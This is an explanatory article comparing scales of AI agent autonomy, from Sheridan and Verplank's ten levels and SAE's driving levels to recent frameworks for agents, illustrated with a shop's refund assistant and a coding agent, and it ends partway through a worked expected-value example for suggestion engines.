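# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: what suggestion engines, copilots and autonomous agents promise their users

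## What an autonomy level describes

A level of autonomy is a rating of how much a machine does without its user. Engineers began drawing up such ratings in the 1970s for remotely controlled underwater machines, and later for cars. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which can browse websites, edit files, send messages and spend money on someone's behalf. The rating matters to users because it also determines their share of the work, which usually includes monitoring the machine. Most companies call an AI product an assistant, a copilot or an autonomous agent instead of giving it a numbered level, and buyers infer from the label how closely they need to watch it.

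### Agents, autonomy, agency and capability

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) narrows this to software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment, such as a desktop computer or a company's help desk. Tools are the software that lets an agent act there, such as a web browser, a payment form or a program for running code. An agent's user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent.

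People often confuse autonomy, agency and capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They concede in a footnote that some readers will deny that software has intentions, and they use "intention" loosely to mean whatever starts an action. In a product, agency amounts to the range of actions that the agent's tools and access allow. Capability is how well the system performs a task, which is what most benchmarks measure.

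Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency using two hypothetical agents. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. A developer who is worried about what an agent might do can therefore take away some of its tools or make it consult its user.

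Capability is also distinct from autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a small, well-defined job. Roboticists have tended to define autonomy as an *ability* to go for long periods without an operator, which builds capability into the definition. Feng and colleagues instead write "designed to operate", to argue that autonomy is a choice developers make and not an automatic result of better models. That seems right, but the separation is not total, and they grant that capability may influence autonomy. A shop can let an agent that misreads every fifth order number run unattended, but it will soon stop doing so.

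### One refund, three systems

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to ask for his $40 back because his kettle arrived cracked. A clerk at the shop's help desk works with an AI assistant. The clerk is the assistant's user. The customer is not a user, because he made his request to the shop rather than to the assistant, and his email is part of the assistant's environment.

The assistant might draft a reply and recommend a refund. The reply goes out only if the clerk accepts it, and she makes the payment herself. Such an assistant is a *suggestion engine*, a system that proposes actions but changes nothing until the user accepts.

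Or the system might find the order, fill in the refund form, write the reply, and show both to the clerk with an "approve" button. It can look up the order without asking, but it cannot pay the refund until she clicks the button. That makes it a *copilot*, a system that shares the work and needs the user's agreement before consequential steps.

The agent might instead pay the $40, send the reply, and add a line to the report that the clerk reads at the end of the day. If the customer had wanted $4,000, it might have stopped to ask first. An agent that works this way is an *autonomous actor*, which plans and acts on a goal and involves the user only in exceptional cases or afterwards.

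The terms "suggestion engine", "copilot" and "autonomous agent" have no settled meaning in the industry. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. They think the copilot metaphor fits the lowest level, where the user does the planning and the agent helps on demand, and they give Microsoft Copilot as their example. In that sense of the word, a product sold as a copilot may be little more than a suggestion engine.

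The same language model could run all three assistants and write the same apology, so autonomy can rise while capability stays fixed. Agency may or may not rise with autonomy. For example, the shop can build its suggestion engine without a payment tool, or with one that stays locked until the clerk consents. The clerk's screen normally looks the same either way, but the difference matters when something breaks, because an assistant without a payment tool cannot pay by mistake.

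### Declared, configured and actual autonomy

In the example so far, everyone knows which of the three assistants the shop has. In practice, there are three places to check, and they can conflict.

*Declared autonomy* is what the system does without the user, according to its name, marketing, documentation and interface. *Configured autonomy* is what its current settings and permissions allow it to do without the user. *Actual autonomy* is what people observe it doing without the user.

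The autonomy level a vendor declares can differ from the one a customer configures. For example, a vendor advertises an assistant that handles refunds by itself, but a cautious shop manager sets it to ask before every payment. A clerk who has seen only the advertisement leaves for a long weekend and comes back to forty unpaid refunds. The opposite case is harder to notice and probably worse. The vendor calls the product a copilot, but a previous manager switched on automatic payment for anything under $50. A new clerk assumes from the name that she will see every refund before it is paid, while the assistant pays the small ones without showing her.

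Configured and actual autonomy can also differ. The settings might let the assistant pay any refund under $50, but it hands the kettle case back to the clerk because the customer's photograph is blurred. Its actual autonomy is then lower than its configured autonomy, and the clerk loses little more than some time. Or the settings might require the clerk's approval, but a fault in the connection to the payment system lets the refund through before she has clicked. Actual autonomy is then higher than configured, and the settings page wouldn't show it.

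Declared and actual autonomy can differ even when the software follows its settings exactly. In the case of the forty unpaid refunds, nothing malfunctioned, but the assistant did less on its own than the advertisement had led the clerk to expect.

Only actual autonomy affects the customer's money, and it is the hardest of the three to know. Anyone can read the advertisement, and an administrator can read the settings, but to learn the actual autonomy somebody has to watch what the system does over enough cases to include some unusual ones. Feng and colleagues' definition does not quite cover actual autonomy, because it describes an agent's *designed* autonomy. That is what the developers planned, and the agent may behave differently if, for example, a payment system is misconfigured.

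### Where the ladder came from

The idea of grading automation in steps goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which covers how people control underwater vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe working depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs on its own. The practical course was to give remote-controlled machines modest computer help while a human went on planning and supervising. An operator might *share* control, working on the same task as the computer at the same time, or *trade* it, handing over a stretch of the task completely and taking it back later. Both arrangements fall between manual and fully automatic control. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank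 proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

The scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set the standard version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The middle column below paraphrases their version, and the right-hand column applies it to the kettle.

| Level | What the computer does | The refund |
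| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk reads the email, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every remedy the shop allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows "refund" and "replacement" |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a $40 refund |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It pays when the clerk clicks |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | It pays in ten minutes unless she cancels |
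| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It pays and sends her a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | It pays, and she can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It pays, and tells her only about refunds it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It pays whatever it settles on, and she has no say |

A suggestion engine sits somewhere in levels 2 to 4, a copilot at level 5, and an autonomous actor at level 7 or above. Level 6 is awkward to place. Its interface could look almost identical to that of level 5, where a refund is blocked unless the clerk approves it, but at level 6 the refund goes through if the clerk doesn't respond.

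The steps also measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 are about who comes up with the options, 5 and 6 are about consent, and 7 to 9 are about what the human learns afterwards. Combining these in a single scale makes it memorable, but wrongly implies that the three always rise together. Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though the same textbook notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

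Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, dealt with part of the problem by splitting the task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the kettle example, gathering means reading the email and pulling up the order, and analysis means judging whether the photograph shows a crack and whether the purchase is recent enough. The choice is between a refund and a replacement, and the final stage is the payment. The copilot version of the assistant fully automates gathering and analysis, only recommends a choice, and automates the payment once the clerk has agreed.

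A single number would hide that profile, which matters to the clerk. She can veto the choice, but she decides using information she neither collected nor analysed. If the assistant has matched the email to the wrong order, she sees a tidy form with the wrong order on it. Her approval at the third stage does not check the first two unless she redoes them. Parasuraman and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they argued that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and can leave the operator with new coordination work.

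Automated driving raised the question of who is watching while the machine works, which the ten-level scale leaves in the background. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its driving scale, J3016, in 2014. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard began as common technical terminology and expanded over time to recognize the human roles in driving. The short descriptions of the levels, which run from 0 to 5, show this change. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) called Level 2 "partial driving automation" and Level 3 "conditional driving automation", but a driver could not learn from either phrase whether she may look at her phone. In SAE International's September 2026 revision of the *Taxonomy and Definitions*, Level 2 is driver support for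 steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. Level 4 is still limited to defined conditions, but nobody has to drive to mitigate risk. Level 5 extends the conditions to everything a human could drive in.

A public chart from SAE International (2021) includes a row for what the human in the driver's seat has to do, and it groups the features into driver support (up to Level 2) and automated driving (from Level 3). On a given stretch of motorway, a car may steer, brake and accelerate by itself at both Level 2 and Level 3, but the person has to watch the road only at Level 2.

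Several of SAE International's rules for applying its levels also work well for software. SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. Similarly, the shop's assistant might send delivery updates on its own but still ask about refunds. SAE also defines each party's role by the system's design, not by how the party performs. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading is still responsible for checking, and the assistant is still a copilot. The level therefore shows who was responsible for checking, but not whether they checked.

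Levels from different scales do not convert neatly. SAE excludes warnings and momentary interventions, such as automatic emergency braking, from its definition of driving automation because they do not change the driver's role. An assistant that only makes suggestions would presumably count as no automation under that definition, but it is at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A higher SAE level is also not a safety grade, since SAE describes the document as a taxonomy and explicitly not as a safety standard. An interviewee in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) defends the taxonomy as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent. The interviewer remarks that carmakers and suppliers have their own terms because they want a market advantage. Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example.

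### What the user needs to know

Whatever a system's level number or brand name, its user needs to know who starts the work, who plans it, who acts, who checks, and who can undo the result. For the three versions of the refund assistant, the answers are roughly as follows.

| | Suggestion engine | Copilot | Autonomous actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts? | The clerk, or the assistant with an unrequested draft | Usually the clerk, who hands over the email | The assistant, when the email arrives |
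| Who plans? | The clerk | The assistant proposes and the clerk can change the plan | The assistant |
| Who acts? | The clerk | The assistant, after the clerk approves | The assistant |
| Who checks? | The clerk, before anything happens | The clerk, when the assistant asks for approval | The clerk, from the daily report, if she reads it |
| Who can undo? | The clerk deletes the draft | The clerk can refuse beforehand; afterwards she needs a reversal | The clerk, if she notices in time and a reversal is possible |

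The first row is less informative than it looks, because a suggestion engine can start work unasked and show drafts all day without having much autonomy. None of the drafts takes effect until the clerk accepts it.

The older scales are least useful for the last row. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 lets the human veto an action, but only before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards the human is at best informed, which doesn't let them take back a payment. How much that matters depends more on the action than on the level. The clerk can delete a draft in a second and can perhaps reverse a payment if the bank cooperates, but she can't take back the email that came with it once the customer has read it.

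## How the main scales classify AI agents

The main scales for AI agents measure different things, so the same agent can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another. Because a single number cannot show who starts a task, plans it, carries it out, checks it and undoes it, anyone who designs a scale has to choose one of these questions or a different one.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role. They follow one agent and one request through all five levels, so that only the user's role changes. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user asks it to help her find out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

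At L1 the user is an *operator* who does the planning. She breaks the question into parts, decides to read some reports before looking at any data, and opens each program herself. The agent helps within each program. It suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarizes a report when she presses a button, and completes lines of code when she starts on a chart. It acts only when she asks it to or when she approves something it proposed unasked. It leaves her the decisions that depend on her preferences, such as which data source to trust. Feng and colleagues think L1 suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn a job rather than hand it over. They leave open where the user's long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, and even an agent that searches for related papers does a little planning.

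At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, and the agent can work on its own tasks while she works on hers. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it directly, deleting some steps and keeping others for herself. In the example, the agent reads and summarizes reports while she forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When it reaches a paywall it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. They write in a shared document, where she can change the agent's text. If the agent keeps repeating the same searches or cites papers that don't exist, she takes over that task and finishes it. L2 agents therefore need a way to pass control in both directions and a shared record of progress. L2 is less convenient for her than L1 because the agent may be busy with a long task when she needs help.

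At L3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks her for expertise and preferences. If she wants no statistics until she has seen the research questions, she tells the agent and it produces a new plan without that step, whereas at L2 she would delete the step herself. She can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask it to redo things, but she may have no way to edit its output or take over the work. An "approve" button isn't enough of an interface at this level, because the agent needs answers longer than yes or no. It also needs some idea of what she knows, and Feng and colleagues suggest that an L3 agent may need a training period with each user before it is fully useful.

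At L4 she is an *approver*. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It involves her only when it can't proceed alone, for instance because of a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs her approval. She can specify such actions in advance, such as every login. In the example, the agent skips the articles it can't open, chooses its own datasets, and asks her for the access key to an analysis tool. If she doesn't have one, it changes the analysis. She still makes decisions, but on proposals the agent has already made. Before compiling the report, it asks her to confirm a casual, bullet-pointed format, where an L3 agent might have asked her what she wanted. Feng and colleagues worry that people in this position stop reading what they approve, and that an agent may not reliably recognize which of its actions are consequential.

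At L5 the user is an *observer*. The agent makes every decision, and when it runs into an obstacle it keeps trying or finds a way round. The user can read its activity log and shut everything off with an emergency switch, but she can't answer a question or correct a step, because the agent has no channel for either. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when nobody can correct them. They make exceptions for work so complicated that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and for sealed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

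An agent that asks for the user's opinion is at L3 or below on this scale, and one that lets her rewrite its work is probably at L2 or below. Seeing an agent stop once for a missing password isn't enough to place it, because agents at every level from L1 to L4 do that. The scale is therefore fairly practical for someone who has used an agent for a week, but much less so for someone deciding whether to buy it.

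### Scales that measure something else

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six levels of autonomy alongside its main scale, which grades how well and how broadly AI systems perform on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The autonomy levels are named after the AI's role instead of the user's. At Level 0 there is no AI. At Level 1 the AI is a tool that takes over dull sub-tasks, as a grammar checker does. At Level 2 it is a consultant with a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at Level 4 an expert that leads the work while a human gives guidance or does parts of it, and at Level 5 a fully autonomous agent.

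The names in the two scales are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a human who advises an agent that does most of the work, while Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that does nothing until a human asks. "Collaborator" is L2 in the first scale and Level 3 in the second.

Morris and colleagues also tie autonomy to capability more closely, holding that better performance "unlocks" higher levels. In 2023 they listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. Feng and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including this one, associate powerful capabilities only with the higher levels. The objection is only partly fair, because Morris and colleagues write that progress in capability unlocks ways of working without determining them, and that the right level need not be the highest one available. They even defend Level 0, on the grounds that when cars can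 drive themselves anywhere, learner drivers will still need a car without automation, and so will everyone else when the sensors fail in a storm.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines its five levels by how far the model decides what the program does next, rather than by the role of the user or the AI. The help desk's refund assistant can illustrate all five. If the model writes an apology and the program just prints it, the model is a "simple processor" with no effect on what the program does next. If the model judges whether an email is a complaint, and the program follows one of two paths accordingly, the model is a "router". In a "tool call", the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as which order to look up. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to take another step and which one. A "fully autonomous agent",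 the highest level, writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at the AI company Hugging Face, specify who is in control at each level. On their scale, humans decide which functions a multi-step agent has, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fully autonomous level, the system alone is in control. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

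*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's driving levels to AI agents in general. Its scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and describes how much a system can do without direction from its *principal* (whoever the agent works for). At A.1, the system can do a single automated task. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything without oversight in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5, it needs no oversight at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think A.5 is desirable unless the system has very limited capabilities, robust alignment with human goals, and effects that stay contained.

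Their autonomy scale is one of four. The others rate an agent's efficacy (how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. They point out that an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades differs greatly from one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Efficacy is close to what Feng and colleagues call agency, since both depend heavily on an agent's tools and surroundings.

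*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes a scale based on what a human authorizes. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents it as unfinished. At Level 1, a human approves each action. At Level 2, the human approves a plan, such as one for reorganizing a program's code, and the AI then makes dozens of changes without asking again. At Level 3, the human sets boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and the AI refers anything beyond them to the human. At Level 4, the human only watches for anomalies. Level 5 systems set their own goals, and Reavis considers them unfit for business use today.

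*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), written for software engineers, defines six levels. A Level 0 agent makes suggestions, and a Level 1 agent edits files and runs commands but asks before doing anything consequential. At Level 2, the engineer gives the agent a bounded task. At Level 3, the engineer gives it a measurable goal, which it pursues until it meets a stopping condition. At Level 4, the engineer runs many agents in parallel. At Level 5, a manager agent assigns the work and calls on people only for exceptions.

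### One coding agent on each scale

A software developer at the online shop asks a coding agent to fix a slow checkout page. The agent reads the code, traces the delay to a database query, draws up a plan, writes a faster query and tests it. It stops before every command, even one that only lists the files in a folder, and waits for her to click "allow".

| Scale | What it measures | Lowest and highest levels | The coding agent |
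| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L1 operator, L5 observer | Low, but it fits no level neatly |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 0 no AI, 5 AI as an agent | 2, or arguably 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much program flow the model controls | Simple processor, fully autonomous agent | At or just below the top |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system can do without its principal | A.0 no autonomy, A.5 full autonomy | Probably A.2 |
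| Reavis | What a human authorizes | 0 human execution, 5 self-directed | 1 |
| Osmani | How far one agent goes, then how many run | 0 assist, 5 managed by exception | 1 |

Reavis's scale is the easiest to apply because his example of Level 1 is a coding assistant that presents each action for review. Osmani's Level 1 fits nearly as well, although an agent at that level would list the files without asking.

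A coding agent that makes its own plan but needs a developer's approval before it acts doesn't fit neatly into any level of Feng and colleagues' scale. L1 requires approval, but it also has the user manage the plan, and an agent that plans for itself is typical of L3 and above. L3 doesn't fit because the developer isn't contributing expertise when she allows the agent to list some files. L4 calls the user an "approver", but an L4 agent would consult her only about blockers and consequential actions. Feng and colleagues count an agent like this as low in autonomy but don't assign it a level. L1 is probably the nearest, but a developer who relied on that label would expect to be in charge of the plan, when she may in fact approve forty sensible-looking commands without having chosen what they are meant to achieve.

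Morris and colleagues give code generation as an example of Level 2, and this agent too starts only when someone calls on it. But once started, it drives the work while the developer provides feedback, which is how they describe Level 4. Its constant requests for permission don't affect its level much, because they define levels by the AI's contribution.

The largest disagreement concerns Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The model in the coding agent chooses its own steps, so it is at least a multi-step agent, and it writes and runs new code, which is their description of the top level. Elsewhere in the paper, they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that do this beyond predefined constraints. A compulsory click is surely a constraint, so on that reading the agent drops a level. Either way, it ranks far higher than it does on Reavis's scale. This is sensible because a developer who gets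 tired of clicking can switch the prompts off, and the same model can then run the whole job alone. Mitchell and colleagues' levels are a better guide to what the agent would do without the prompts, while Reavis's levels better describe how it works with them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is adapted from driving, and none of its levels, from A.0 to A.5, describes what the coding agent's developer has to do. She must judge each request carefully, but she doesn't have to react quickly, because the agent can wait all weekend for her answer. A.2 seems the best fit, since the agent can do a range of tasks and the developer has to stay engaged. But A.2 also requires the human to be ready to take control at any time. That requirement comes from cars, which can't pause in the middle of a motorway while the driver decides what to do.

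Feng and colleagues put the copilot metaphor at L1, although most people would put copilots somewhere in the middle of a scale. They chose L1 because the products they have in mind stay in the background until someone summons them. In aviation, a copilot can fly the aircraft, and the two pilots pass the controls back and forth, which sounds more like L2. The name "Copilot" doesn't determine a product's level, since Feng and colleagues place GitHub's Copilot agent two levels above Microsoft Copilot.

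The scales also define the highest level differently. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent cannot receive help from its user. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 agent can determine when to consult humans, and Osmani's Level 5 system escalates to them under set conditions, so Feng and colleagues might classify either as L4. If a vendor advertises "Level 5 autonomy" without naming the scale, buyers can't tell whether the product will ever request their input.

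### The case against a single ladder

Some critics trace these disagreements to the attempt to rank autonomy on a single line, rather than to untidy drafting that a standards body could fix by choosing one scale.

An early challenge came in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report on drones and other military systems by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) gives the board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* explains that the board meant the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, not computers that decide for themselves what to do. If autonomy belongs to particular actions, a whole machine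 doesn't have a level. A drone can hold its altitude unaided while a person chooses every place it flies to, and an average of the two would not be useful. The board urged the department to adopt a framework with three facets, including the scope of control.

Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, list among their myths the ideas that autonomy has one dimension and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning such systems. They separate a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control. The coding agent, for example, could perhaps finish the whole repair unaided but isn't free to list a folder. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar separation for AI systems, with one set of levels for the degree of supervision and another for autonomy as a capability.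 Much of the disagreement over the coding agent arises because Reavis's levels are about supervision, while Mitchell and colleagues' levels are about what the software can do if nobody stops it.

According to Morris and colleagues, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. Suppose the developer asks an agent to rename a function throughout the shop's software. The agent shows her a preview before changing 400 files, and she can stop it halfway or restore every file with one click. She does almost none of the work, but she has more control over the result than if she had edited the files by hand and lost track of a few.

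This objection is especially serious for Feng and colleagues' scale, because they mostly reduce the user's controls as the agent does more by itself. An agent could come to its user only with blockers, as at L4, but let her take over at any moment, as at L2. Its developer would arguably have made the safest kind of L4 agent, but the L4 rating wouldn't reflect that. Feng and colleagues present their examples as sketches rather than prescriptions, so the developer can keep the takeover button, but a buyer who sees only "L4" won't know whether the agent has one.

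Osmani's complaint arises because one engineer can run a growing number of agents. He discusses a popular ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge, which starts with no AI and ends with engineers who build their own system for coordinating agents. Osmani thinks that such a ladder conflates how far a person lets one agent work alone with how well they can coordinate many. He calls the first "agency", although it is closer to autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense, and the second "orchestration". An engineer who leaves one agent to work all night scores high on agency and low on orchestration. The reverse is true of an engineer who has ten agents open, each waiting for permission to run its next command, so neither is simply further up the ladder.

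Osmani nevertheless puts his own six levels on a single scale, with orchestration near the top. He argues that this is simpler and that engineers work at several levels in an ordinary day anyway. It is simpler, but his scale has the same fault he found in Yegge's. The engineer with ten agents waiting for permission could claim Level 4 for running agents in parallel or Level 1 for approving each action, so her employer would learn little from either number.

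### What a coarse level is still good for

Supporters of levels can accept most of this and still argue that users need to know their own role, and that a rough answer is often enough. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about software that manages and analyses data. People use the term "data agent" both for programs that answer one query at a time and for systems that run an entire analysis. A user who doesn't know which kind she has may reject good results or rely on bad ones, and if something goes wrong, it is unclear whether she or the vendor is responsible. The survey therefore proposes six levels modelled on SAE's, which it says gave users, manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language.

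Some evidence suggests that users of AI agents lack this knowledge. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role during the interaction. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't predict how far the agent would go with it. Even a crude label such as "this agent will stop and ask you before it buys anything" would help them. The study doesn't show that a level number would help, and "L3" by itself probably wouldn't.

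Levels are also convenient for people who assess many agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But assessors can inspect the system and read the definitions, so their success with the scale is weak evidence that ordinary users would understand it.

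Coarser scales may even work better. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels for medical agents. In assisted operation, the agent suggests and the clinician decides. In cooperative operation, the agent breaks up the task and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before acting on it and can override it. In fully autonomous operation, the agent runs the whole workflow and refers exceptions to a human. The coding agent that fitted none of Feng and colleagues' levels fits easily into the cooperative level, which combines planning by the agent with review by a human. Reavis also wonders whether three levels would be enough. However, the cooperative level includes both agents that ask about every command and agents that ask once an hour, and the user's day is very different with each.

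The critics are right that a level describes an agent poorly. Engineers who design an agent, or investigators who want to know why it failed, should list its functions, permissions and controls separately. But the developer with the slow checkout page mostly wants to know whether she can leave the agent unattended, and a coarse level can tell her that if it applies to a particular kind of work rather than the whole product. SAE already rates the feature in use rather than the car, and Reavis asks whether one system might have Level 3 autonomy for some actions and Level 1 for others. A level for each kind of action also fits the Defense Science Board's definition, so the objection based on that definition applies more to careless use of levels than to levels themselves.

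Shneiderman's and Osmani's objections are harder to accommodate. A user who knows she is an approver still doesn't know whether she can stop or reverse what the agent has done, so a label needs to include that as well. She also doesn't know how much approving she will have to do. If she runs thirty L4 agents, and each needs a decision from her four times an hour, she faces 120 decisions an hour, or one every thirty seconds. She couldn't do that job, even though every agent's label would be correct.

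## Suggestion engines: nothing happens until the user accepts

A suggestion engine promises to change nothing until the user accepts a suggestion. She can safely ignore what it suggests, and anything she accepts counts as her own work. Such systems sit roughly at L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The software mostly keeps this promise, and problems usually come from what people do with the suggestions.

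### How code completion keeps the promise

Code completion is probably the purest example. As a developer types in a code editor, it suggests how the line or function might continue. The developer with the slow checkout page could use it to write the faster database query herself instead of handing the job to an agent.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, by de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues at JetBrains (2026), describes what happens in the company's code editors before a user sees a suggestion. As the user types, a small statistical model called the "trigger" determines whether a suggestion is worth generating. It can use 120 measurements, such as typing speed. If so, a language model writes the suggestion, and a filter may then hide it. Only 31% of the generated suggestions reach the screen.

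GitHub's guide to its Copilot assistant gives the example of a developer typing the opening of a function called CalculateDaysBetweenDates. The rest of the function appears in grey on her screen but is not in her file, so if she ran the program at that moment, it would run without the suggested code.

A developer using GitHub Copilot presses Tab to accept the suggested text or Esc to dismiss it, and GitHub's list of keyboard shortcuts also includes ones for seeing the next or previous suggestion. She can also keep typing, which is how Microsoft tells users of its Visual Studio editor to reject a suggestion. Being able to keep typing does the most to make suggestions safe to ignore, because refusing takes no effort. Even if she has never heard of Copilot, a developer who ignores the grey text ends up with exactly the file she typed. The exception is when she presses Tab to indent a line while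 a suggestion is showing, which accepts the suggestion.

A developer also needs a way to accept only what she agrees with, or the accepted text isn't really hers. According to the manual page *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, users of Visual Studio Code, another Microsoft editor, can accept a suggestion, accept part of it or keep typing. In Visual Studio, Microsoft (2025) added shortcuts that accept one word or one line at a time, so she no longer has to take the whole suggestion and delete what she doesn't want. Microsoft warns that these shortcuts override whatever the same keys did before, so a developer used to the old shortcuts could accept a word by accident.

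Visual Studio Code also offers "next edit suggestions", in which Copilot uses her recent changes to propose another change and where to make it. If she renames a variable in one line, for example, Copilot might propose the new name further down. This is still a suggestion engine, but judging the proposal takes more work than glancing at a grey line next to her cursor, because she has to leave the code she was working on.

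The promise also covers only changes to the user's work. JetBrains offers a small model that runs entirely on the developer's computer and larger ones in the cloud. A cloud model has to receive some of the developer's code before it can suggest anything, so that code has already been sent even if the developer ignores the suggestion.

### Lists and drafts

With other suggestion engines, inattention is less neutral. Suppose the clerk's assistant responds to the email about the cracked kettle with a ranked list: refund, replacement, voucher. She can choose any of them, but she reads "refund" first, and if it seems acceptable she may not read on. Some evidence for this comes from programming. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites work by Oertel and colleagues, who found that encouraging developers to look past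 the first candidate improved the code they adopted without harming their productivity. Without that encouragement, developers presumably settle for the first candidate too often. A list can also influence the clerk's choice by leaving out a remedy, because she then has to think of it herself.

The clerk can edit every word of a drafted reply, but the assistant's wording is the default, so any sentence she overlooks goes to the customer when she sends it. Grey text in an editor, by contrast, stays out of the file unless she accepts it. If a draft promises a refund without asking for the kettle back and she doesn't notice the omission, that becomes the shop's position.

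One partial remedy is to draft less. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read an email, guessed whether it proposed a meeting, and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week of the user's calendar instead of making a poor guess. Similarly, the help desk's engine could leave the refund amount blank when the order is unclear, since the clerk is less likely to overlook a blank than a plausible number.

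### When to stay silent, ask or act

LookOut also estimated from the text of each email how likely the user was to want an appointment, and used that probability to choose whether to do nothing, ask her, or go ahead without asking. Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user.

Let *p* be the probability that she wants the action. For illustration, suppose that acting is worth 1 if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't, because she then has to notice it and reverse it. Asking is worth 0.7 if she wants the action, which is a little less than just getting it, and −0.1 if she doesn't, because she only has to say no. Silence is worth 0 either way. The expected values are then:

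- acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2
- asking: *p* × 0.7 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.1) = 0.8*p* − 0.1
- silence: 0

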